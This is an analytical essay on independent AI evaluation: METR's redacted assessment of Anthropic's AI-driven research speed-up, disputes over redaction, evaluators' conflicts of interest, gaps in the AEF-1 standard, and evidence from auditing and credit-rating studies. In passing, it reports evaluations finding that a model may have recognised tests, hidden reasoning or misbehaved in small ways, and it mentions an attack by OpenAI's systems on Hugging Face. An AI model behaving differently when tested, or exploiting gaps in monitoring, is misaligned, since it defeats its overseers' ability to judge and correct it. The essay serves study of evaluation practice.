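METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 was the first big test of Anthropic's new terms. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's access. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic shared test results for unreleased models and internal data on training, and let METR question researchers who understood the figures. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

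METR was free to share its most general conclusions. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October, but it was much less sure of this.

Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it had removed confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

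The benchmark results that remained can't establish much on their own. METR's main analysis used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about the tasks' relative difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

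Someone who has only the benchmarks could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR's judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see, so although it may well be right, a sceptic has no good way to check it.

AI's contribution to the speed-up is even harder to check. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but readers can't see all the evidence that led it to that conclusion.

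Redactions can also make an evaluator's case look weaker than it is. The evidence METR could publish included informal workplace polls on Slack, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much AI helped them. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A reader who saw these polls but not the stronger redacted evidence might take the whole assessment less seriously than it deserved.

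METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers lose more when ambiguous evidence is redacted, because other experts might interpret it differently but cannot see it. An evaluator's own interests then matter more, and METR's staff disclosed their personal ties to Anthropic in the same assessment.

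The redactions went well beyond those in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* six months earlier. In that report, METR wrote that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly said so. The companies had less to hide from competitors in that report because METR was asking mainly about the risk of losing control of AI agents. Competitors would be more interested in how fast a company is improving its models, and why.

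### Publishing an unwelcome conclusion

The November work also shows how well the new terms can work, because METR published a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

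In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

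Anthropic had a reason to remove this comparison, which made the company's public wording look too confident, but evidently allowed it to be published. This is better evidence of restraint than the unused veto of 20 October, because here there was something embarrassing to remove. The redacted material may still have contained something embarrassing, but METR could have told readers if its conclusions had depended on a redaction it had not described.

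The public learned all this late, though. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and METR's review, and for most of that time readers had only Anthropic's own account. METR needed time to do the work, and nothing suggests that Anthropic delayed it. But if AI is doubling the pace of progress, a four-month delay matters about as much as an eight-month delay did before. Any delay a developer requests adds to the time the evaluation takes.

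### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Nobody involved argues that evaluators should publish everything. A report that explained how to get a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous. A description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an intruder, or a misbehaving model, until the company closed the gap. And if evaluators revealed trade secrets, developers would stop giving them access.

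How long information should stay secret depends on which of these reasons applies. A security flaw stops being sensitive once the company has fixed it, so a short delay is enough. Trade secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, which in AI may take months rather than decades. Instructions for causing mass harm may need to stay secret indefinitely. A company could answer much of the criticism by giving a reason for each redaction and a date for reconsidering it.

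Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is unusual because it is partly a safety argument. The company has called for AI developers to slow down, and publishing information that speeds up its rivals would work against that. It would also cost Anthropic money. The safety and commercial motives lead to the same redactions, so outsiders, and perhaps even people at Anthropic, can't tell how much each contributed.

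A developer also has an interest in what it redacts. Embarrassing information is nearly always non-public, so a right to redact anything non-public lets the company remove facts that threaten only its reputation. An evaluator who knows what the company removed can object. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report in March 2026 and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* puts the number of redacted passages at five. METR's discussion gives readers an outside opinion on whether the redactions were fair, but METR depends on Anthropic for access.

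### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In September 2026, six weeks before the heavily redacted assessment, Cotra called on evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they could. Cotra thought this would make lenient evaluators easier to recognise and help AI companies learn from each other. Competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, and attempts to set up a private exchange have run into difficulties. Researchers at AI companies therefore read one another's public reports to learn how rivals handle problems such as monitoring, but Cotra found that those reports rarely give enough detail for anyone to copy the methods.

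Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than the companies' employees do. Cotra expected them to push for safety standards that balance caution and speed differently.

Anthropic's reason for its redactions partly conflicts with the first of these benefits, because Cotra wants competitors to learn from the reports. Cotra's examples concern safety methods, such as monitoring and alignment training, which it would be good for the whole industry to copy. Anthropic says it is worried about information that would help others build more capable models faster. An evaluator could often separate the two kinds of information, but not always, since evidence of how fast a company is progressing may also show how it does so.

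Cotra accepted that evaluators could not be perfectly transparent, because they have limited time and have to negotiate redactions. Cotra's example was METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thought a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be "about as good as mine", but nobody could claim this for readers of the November assessment.

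Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR team inside Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Other researchers can't repeat an analysis of data they aren't allowed to see, however good the original evaluator's access was.

### Who else could read the full version?

A developer that won't publish its evidence could still show it to someone in confidence. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, proposed this to Anthropic in a letter asking for the unredacted version of METR's assessment.

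Anthropic refused. Pip White, who runs the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had conceded the same in November.

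Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. Byrne recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of a publication, but pointed out that it could still be given to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is good. Anthropic's stated concern is what competitors might learn, and a committee of MPs is not a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or about dozens of other legislatures asking for the same thing, but White's letter mentioned neither. MPs would also need technical advisers to understand internal training data, and every extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. A small group of cleared specialists might be safer than a whole committee.

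OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce shows that a developer can agree in advance on who will receive the full findings, though in this case the recipient is a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. Byrne asked that someone the developer had not chosen read the report, and gave Anthropic until 11 December to send it.

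## Personal ties and disclosure rules

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's November assessment had to rely on the judgement of the people who produced it. One of those people was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, along with a checklist from AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation that METR had helped to write. METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a competitor, since the person in talks did not work for Anthropic.

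An organisation can refuse a developer's money, as METR does, but its staff may still have friends, spouses or former colleagues at the developer, or hope to work there themselves. Rules about an organisation's income and contracts mostly don't cover these ties because they belong to individuals.

### How a personal tie can bias an evaluation

Suppose a tester finds a gap in a developer's monitoring system, and the engineer who built the system is a friend. The tester asks the engineer for an explanation, as any careful evaluator would, but accepts it more readily than they would a stranger's. The tester may sincerely believe the explanation was convincing. Even a tester who isn't convinced may dread writing something that could damage a friend's career.

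Friendship can also improve an evaluation. An employee may tell an evaluator who is a friend about a problem the company left out of its official answers. But if the employee says it in confidence, the evaluator can't publish it without betraying the friend.

People who share an office tend to develop similar views about which risks are serious and which practices are normal. An evaluator who shares one with a developer's staff may leave a fact out of a report because nobody there finds it surprising, even though an outsider would.

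Former employees know how a company really works and which official accounts to doubt. They may also feel loyal to the company, own shares in it or hold a grudge against it, and they may have to judge systems they helped to build. So a past job is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean the evaluator will be lenient.

The hope of a job at the developer gives an evaluator a financial motive to avoid harsh findings, even if the evaluator's current employer accepts no money from the developer. In a hypothetical case, a tester at a nonprofit earns $250,000 a year and hopes for a job at the developer that pays $1 million. Over four years, the new job would pay $3 million more. If a harsh finding lowered the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, it would cost the tester $300,000 on average, which is more than the tester's current annual salary.

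The prospect of a job with a developer might also encourage an evaluator to find faults, because a company hiring someone to look for faults in its models may prefer a candidate who has recently found some.

People can feel this pressure even when they aren't in formal talks. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a set of short forum posts, that METR has to compete for staff with the leading AI companies, where pay is rising steeply. Developers might therefore want to hire nearly anyone qualified to evaluate them. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

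### The ties METR has disclosed

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. General disclosures like these are useful warnings, but they don't show whether the person who wrote a particular finding has friends at the company concerned.

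Gyges quoted the statement in September 2026 and praised METR's candour, but thought the statement understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict, and so might one whose managers had that sort of history with the client's managers. Gyges thought that if the same rules applied to METR, it would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

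Gyges's point about managers is sound, because a tester with no friends at Anthropic may have a manager with several. But Gyges also accused Anthropic's chief executive of trying to sabotage regulation by comparing METR to a bank supervisor. Close social ties are very weak evidence for that accusation, though they are good evidence of a conflict of interest.

Gyges also traced a longer chain of relationships through Coefficient Giving, the foundation that once funded METR's parent organisation. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR thanked this person in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at the foundation. The former chief executive had disclosed the marriage publicly and regularly mentioned it at the start of meetings. That is good practice, but telling people in a meeting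 doesn't inform someone who reads a METR report years later.

Another marriage became an issue after METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

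The reply is relevant, because an investigator can't favour a spouse's board before the spouse joins it, unless both already expect the appointment. But it covers only the finished investigation. METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November, after Christiano's appointment became public. For that work, METR would need to address the possible conflict another way, such as by keeping the investigator off the work or disclosing the marriage in the report.

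People also move from developers to evaluators. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. A month later, Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace and company equipment in its offices, according to EconoTimes. This arrangement creates the same kind of closeness as the shared research centre, except that everyone else in the building works for the company under review. The relationships may also last a long time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the same companies periodically, which helps evaluators learn how a company works but also gives friendships time to grow.

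The job talks were the most direct of these ties, because they involved the company under review. METR handled the talks by disclosing them, and the evaluator took part in the assessment. How much this matters depends on when the talks began and what the evaluator did. Someone who had finished checking benchmark scores before Anthropic first contacted them would have a much smaller conflict than someone who was negotiating pay while drafting the conclusions.

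It is also hard to tell which way the talks might have biased the result. METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before alarmed some people in AI safety, but investors may have liked it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because the company's interests were mixed, an evaluator who wanted to please it would have had no obvious answer to give.

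### METR's reasonable-person test

METR says its highest priority is to make its assessments of companies accurate and impartial. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose any that remain in the relevant report. METR also bans donations from company employees, so an evaluator's friend at a developer cannot fund METR.

METR staff use a thought experiment, which Bak-Coleman quotes from the policy, to decide whether a conflict is serious. They write down the full details of any potential conflicts among the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed. Then they consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

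METR's test is stricter than the accountants' rule because it only requires that an imagined outsider would trust the result noticeably less, not that they would conclude the evaluator's judgement was probably compromised. Under METR's test, discussing a job with the company under review would surely count, as would being married to one of its directors.

The policy is also right to include what each person contributed. Most readers wouldn't care that an engineer has a close friend at Anthropic if the engineer only maintains the software that runs the tests, but they would care if the engineer decided which incidents to leave out of the report.

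The weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge what a reasonable person would think. Someone who has worked for years among people from AI companies may think of these friendships as ordinary and underestimate how they look to a stranger. METR could publish the details and let readers judge, but this would expose the private lives of its staff and their friends.

Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The firm could apply METR's own test to the confidential details and publish only its conclusions. Paying the reviewer would itself create a conflict, but an accounting firm with many other clients would have little reason to protect METR.

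The promise to reduce conflicts "where possible" also leaves METR to decide what is possible. METR could have moved the evaluator to other work instead of disclosing the job talks. That may have been difficult, because the assessment took eleven weeks and relied on confidential information that a replacement would have needed time to understand. Readers could judge these decisions better if METR explained, for each conflict it discloses, why it did not remove the person.

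### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that evaluate AI, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce and METR, two of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded assessor programme, therefore helped to set the standard for their own field.

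AEF-1 is voluntary. Part of it lists conditions that a finished evaluation should meet, for example that the developer did not control the evaluator. A checklist turns these conditions into questions, and the evaluator can publish its answers with the report, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

On conflicts of interest, some of AEF-1's rules are much stricter than others:

| Tie | Treatment in AEF-1 |
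|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator, through its organisation or its finances | Not allowed |
| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it |
| Someone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | The checklist has a specific question |
| Someone on the team recently worked or consulted for the developer | No specific question |
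| Someone on the team is discussing a job with the developer | No specific question |
| Any other potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator must disclose it clearly |

The last row matters because a general duty requires the evaluator to recognise a conflict before disclosing it. An evaluator who took that duty seriously would disclose job talks and recent employment, because both are plainly potential conflicts. But a specific question would work even if the evaluator had not thought of the conflict, and would make it much harder to leave one out by accident.

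The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) set firmer conditions. It would rule out organisations that the leading AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant commercial business with them. Accenture's work with Claude would seem to break the condition on commercial business. The letter would also forbid any reward that depends on the findings.

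More than 100 people signed the letter, all in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a member of METR's policy staff and the chief executive of Transluce. The letter calls on evaluators to disclose and reduce potential conflicts, but like AEF-1, it is more precise about organisations than about the people in them. Its specific minimum conditions don't mention friends, relatives or past jobs.

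### Bak-Coleman's first critique: a closely connected field

Bak-Coleman's first critique, on 28 November, was mostly about how closely connected the field is. Bak-Coleman found the same people and donors repeatedly among the Forum's twelve member organisations. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another evaluation group, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later worked for a charity that funds AI safety.

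Bak-Coleman mapped these links and concluded that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three kinds of organization. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same pattern in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures", and doubted that anyone would call the evaluator independent just because a charity stood between it and the oil companies.

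The comparison explains why many outsiders will distrust these evaluators, whatever the quality of their work. But a map of connections can't show which of them have any effect. Most experts in this young field have worked with each other, so the map would show many connections even if everyone were honest. Many of these people also changed jobs because they were worried about AI companies, while people who move from oil companies to lobby groups usually have other reasons.

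Bak-Coleman expected objections of this kind, for instance that former employees had sold their shares or changed their minds. Bak-Coleman replied that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to see the evaluators as legitimate. This fairly describes independence in appearance, but it doesn't show that the evaluators lack independence of mind.

### Bak-Coleman's second critique: gaps in AEF-1

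Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, but it did not reassure him. In his second critique, on 3 December, he went through the standard looking for conflicts of interest that no specific question on its checklist would catch.

He first complained that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. He also found that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references were about AI, and saw no sign that it had drawn on the large literature on conflicts of interest. The comparison of lengths is unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. The complaint about the literature is more serious, because medicine already has rules for several of the situations that AEF-1 leaves out.

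**Recent employment and consulting.** The question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left OpenAI last week could help evaluate one of its systems today, and the answer would still be "No". By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the 48 months before a paper is submitted as relevant.

Bak-Coleman gave two examples. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job. Another researcher advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health.

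Bak-Coleman is right about the wording of the question. Neither researcher hid the earlier work, so he was able to find it, but few readers of a report will search its contributors' websites. The second case also involves a mild form of self-review, although persuasion and mental health are different subjects.

**Job offers.** The same question misses jobs that an evaluator hopes to get. Bak-Coleman's example is the November assessment, in which METR answered "No" on the checklist but disclosed the talks elsewhere. A less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks at all.

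AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. In principle, OpenAI could control the finances of an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking this rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held.

This looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice, because the question about employment does cover competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a clearer rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines, under which a tie to a company counts if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline covers. Bak-Coleman's example was Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, though he acknowledged that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

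In Bak-Coleman's parable, a brother gives his sister his shares before he evaluates her company. None of the checklist's specific questions would cover this, but the general duty to disclose should, since anyone would see that a sister's financial interest is a potential conflict.

Friendships are harder to write a rule about. Nobody can list everyone they like, and most people would resent having to publish such a list. A narrower question would provide most of the benefit, such as whether anyone on the team has a partner, close relative or close friend who worked on the system or is answering questions about it. This would cover the people whose work the evaluator has to judge without requiring the evaluator to disclose other relationships.

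Bak-Coleman also argued that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from influencing today's evaluation through its power over access to the next model. He is right, but no checklist could prevent this. If a checklist included a question about this power, every evaluator of a closed model would have to give the same answer, which would tell readers very little. The Forum's letter deals with the problem more directly by calling for protection from retaliation when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and for funding that would continue even then. It doesn't specifically guarantee an evaluator access to the next model.

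The last complaint was that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These stakes probably influence an evaluator much less than a job offer would.

The gaps in the checklist show that an evaluator with a serious conflict could complete it honestly and still look independent. They don't show that the evaluations that use AEF-1 are "clearly captured", as Bak-Coleman called them. His best example comes from a disclosure METR chose to make, which suggests some evaluators are more open than the checklist requires.

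### Would stricter rules leave enough evaluators?

In the usual defence of these ties, AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to judge what the models can do.

Both claims are plausible. METR is small enough that losing even a few people from an assessment would weaken it. Former employees also know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as which internal tests the researchers trust.

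A strict ban could easily exclude too many evaluators. In December 2026, a 48-month look-back would reach to December 2022, three months before METR's first listed evaluation, and would cover almost the entire history of outside testing of AI models. If the ban also applied to people who had worked for competitors, someone who spent a year at Google DeepMind in 2023 could not evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI either. The ban would then exclude almost everyone with recent experience inside a leading developer.

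But this is an argument against banning people, and PNAS's rule only requires authors to disclose. Requiring experts to disclose a past job shrinks the pool only if some of them would rather leave than disclose it.

Under the cardiologists' rule, a panel member with a more serious conflict may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI engineer on its staff explain how OpenAI's monitoring works, while other staff decide whether it is good enough. They might still defer to the engineer, especially if they know much less about the subject, but they would be responsible for the conclusion.

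The alternatives to the existing evaluators have conflicts too. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the safety groups are too close to the leading companies. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That would replace friendships with commercial and national rivalry, giving each reviewer a reason to exaggerate the other's faults. Consultancies have fewer personal ties to the AI companies but often do more business with them. A complete outsider may have neither kind of tie, but would need a long time to learn the work, probably from the company's own staff.

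So the shortage of experts is a good reason to let people with ties take part, but a poor reason for leaving the ties out of the checklist. The Forum could close most of the gaps Bak-Coleman found with a few more questions:

- Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer or a competitor in the past four years?
- Did anyone discuss a job with either during the evaluation?
- Does anyone's partner or close relative work for either, or own shares in it?
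- What did each of these people contribute to the report?

An evaluator could answer these questions without naming anyone. METR's policy already requires staff to record most of this information, and METR published the most awkward part unprompted for the November assessment.

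## Evidence on whether dual roles change findings

A personal or financial tie gives an evaluator a reason to go easy on a developer, but people often don't act on such reasons. The best way to test whether ties change findings would be to compare many evaluators who have them with many who don't, but the field of AI evaluation is too young and too small for that. The evidence consists of a short record of published reviews and much more research on auditors, credit raters, drug companies and financial advisers.

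### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports

METR's five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most useful record from AI, because the same evaluator judged the same developer repeatedly and published its opinion each time. METR had also suggested changes to some of these reports, so if reviewing work it had helped shape made it more lenient, that might show up here. The table's verdict for October 2026 comes from the heading for that review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

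| Review | Subject | Terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR saw unredacted drafts, received written answers and interviewed staff | Risk is low, but some of Anthropic's conclusions may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | METR saw the unredacted report and received answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible, and several supporting claims are weak |
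| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | METR saw additional non-public material | The report does not adequately support its conclusion, but other evidence shows that risk is very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review | Risk is low, but the methodology is questionable |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of 15 July | METR saw the private report and extensive internal data, and Anthropic could redact non-public information | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold |

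METR made substantial criticisms of Anthropic's October 2025 argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It said the claim was vague about which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple thoughts, such as the model noticing that it was being tested. METR also thought the model could in theory act on bad goals by something like instinct, which Anthropic's tests might not reveal, though it considered this unlikely.

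In March 2026, METR worried that Opus 4.6 had recognised some of Anthropic's tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to fully automate it. By November, this speed-up was the main subject of METR's work at the company.

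This record is evidence against simple capture, in which an evaluator writes whatever the developer wants. A captured evaluator would not have announced in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, or identified a weakness that became more important as the models improved.

A critical review can't show that the reviewer is unbiased, because an unbiased reviewer might have been harsher. METR also agreed every time that the risk was low. Reviews like these could come from a reviewer who wanted to seem independent without causing serious trouble, or from an honest reviewer if the models were fairly safe.

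Five favourable reports in a row are weak evidence of whether an evaluator is honest or lenient. In the hypothetical example from the discussion of publication, the honest evaluator gave safe models a favourable report 90% of the time. An evaluator who softened half of all adverse findings would give them one 95% of the time. If all the models were safe, the honest evaluator would have a 59% chance of giving five favourable reports in a row, and the lenient one a 77% chance. After seeing five such reports, a reader who had thought honesty and leniency equally likely would put the chance of leniency at 57%.

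Reports on risky models would show a clearer difference between the two evaluators, because the honest one would give these models favourable reports only 30% of the time, compared with 65% for the lenient one. But readers would have to know from another source that the models were risky.

METR's use of outside evidence is also open to two interpretations. In March 2026, it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it relied partly on its own tests of the model. Ignoring this evidence would have given readers a worse estimate of the risk. However, a reviewer inclined to agree with a developer could look for outside evidence only when the developer's argument failed. Reviewers could rule this out by deciding, before they read the developer's case, what outside evidence they will consider.

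Five reviews are too few to separate the effect of their terms from everything else that varied. METR affirmed Anthropic's view in October 2026, when the company had a veto, and disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold two weeks later, when it had none. But the November team had far more information and was examining a different risk. Jurkovic and colleagues also wrote that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of the October text, and that they altered only minor wording, clarifications and details of method.

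No published study appears to have compared evaluators with and without ties to a developer on the same model. Several outside teams tested GPT-5, but they looked for different dangers. Researchers could run a small experiment with a model anyone can download. They could give many testers the same model and instructions, tell a randomly chosen half that its developer might hire them for further work, and compare the reports. This would measure the effect of only one kind of tie on one kind of task.

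### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Researchers in other fields have run experiments like this on real inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting factories must choose and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories, keeping about half under the old rules as a control group (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

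For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the factory.
- Engineers returned to some factories, without warning the auditors which ones, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also visited factories in the control group, so the researchers knew roughly what an honest report would have contained. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. The engineers found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit.

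Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is probably the most important result for AI evaluation, where people often defend an arrangement by vouching for the evaluators' integrity. The experiment shows how much the same person's reports can depend on the terms of the job, although AI evaluators may well have more integrity than Gujarat's auditors did.

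AI developers also choose most of their evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Frontier safety policies set thresholds too, and a company has a reason to end up just below them. For example, Anthropic's central estimate of its own research speed-up was just under a factor of two. A single estimate near a threshold isn't evidence of manipulation, since the true value may be there. Duflo and colleagues could identify a pattern because they had readings from hundreds of factories and independent measurements showing that most of the true values were higher.

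Nobody can go back to an AI company with a better instrument and measure how dangerous its model was. The audit market in Gujarat also had many competing firms selling cheap, routine work, so a factory could easily replace an auditor who reported honestly. A developer that dropped METR would have far fewer replacements to choose from and would attract much more attention. The experiment also tested its changes together, so its results don't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements, which would be the hardest part to copy in AI.

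### When the judge also sells other services

Accenture's other business with Anthropic closely resembles a practice in credit rating. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and some agencies also sell consulting and similar services to the companies they rate. Becker and Baghai explained in a 2018 summary of their research that regulations, contracts and investment rules rely on ratings, and that inflated ratings played an important part in the 2008 financial crisis.

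Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used data from India on which companies bought non-rating services from rating agencies and how much they paid. They compared the ratings a company received from agencies that had sold it such services with its ratings from agencies that had not. This is much more informative than checking whether companies that buy consulting have good ratings, because successful companies may be able to afford more consulting.

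Rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought their other services. In their working paper, Becker and Baghai put the average difference at 0.3 notches. A notch is one step on the rating scale, so this is equivalent to rating three in ten of these companies one step higher.

The agency's clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating. That should not happen if the agency rated them higher because its consulting had turned up reassuring information that other agencies lacked. Both the rating increase and the difference in defaults were larger for companies that had paid more for other services.

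The results support the idea that an evaluator's whole relationship with a developer matters more than the evaluation fee. They also suggest looking for small biases in close cases rather than false reports. A 0.3-notch error would be hard to notice in any one rating, and an equally small bias in an AI evaluation would probably go unnoticed.

Nobody knows whether the effect would be similar in size in AI evaluation. Credit ratings use a common scale, several agencies rate the same company, and defaults eventually expose bad ratings. AI evaluators have no common scale and seldom examine the same question about the same model. The disasters they look for may also never happen, so outcomes may not expose a bad evaluation. The result also concerns financial conflicts of interest, so it applies more to Accenture than to METR.

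Research on company accounts is less clear. Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose how much they pay their auditors for consulting and other non-audit work. Two early studies based on these figures reached different conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson examined about 3,000 companies in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002). Companies that spent relatively more on their auditor's other services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. They also made larger discretionary adjustments to their accounts, meaning estimates that managers can use to move profit from one year to another. Both findings suggest, but do not prove, that auditors let managers improve the numbers.

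In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than 1,000 companies in financial trouble. An auditor who seriously doubts that a company will survive the next year must say so in the audit report, which companies strongly dislike because it frightens lenders. The study found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give this warning.

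Both results could be right, because the studies looked at different kinds of judgement. If a company collapses a few months after a clean report, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue. An optimistic estimate deep in the accounts is much harder to notice. Auditors might therefore defer to clients on small matters but not on large ones.

However, later work weakened the evidence that auditors favored their clients at all. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Non-Audit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the analysis of discretionary adjustments with better controls for each company's performance and found no systematic sign of bias. Companies that are growing fast or changing a lot may both buy more advice and have more unusual accounts, whoever audits them.

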